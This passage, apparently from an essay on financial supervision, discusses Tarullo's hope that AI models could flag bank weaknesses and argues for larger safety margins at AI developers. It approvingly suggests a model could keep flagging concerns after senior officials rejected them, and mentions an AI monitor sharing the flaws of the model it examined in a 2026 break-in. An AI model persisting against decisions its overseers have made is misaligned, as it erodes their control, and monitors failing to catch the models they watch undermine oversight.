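Tarullo's main hope for reform is AI. A model with access to banks' data could flag possible weaknesses, and supervisors would have to record what they did about each one. Because a model has no career to protect, it could keep flagging concerns after senior officials had rejected them. At an AI developer, however, the supervisor's model might share the weaknesses of the model it was examining, as Anthropic's monitor did in one of the 2026 break-ins.

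Tarullo also suggests that moderately higher capital requirements for banks might be prudent, because supervisors will sometimes miss things. The case for larger safety margins at AI developers is stronger, since no central bank or deposit insurer could make up for a margin that proved too small.
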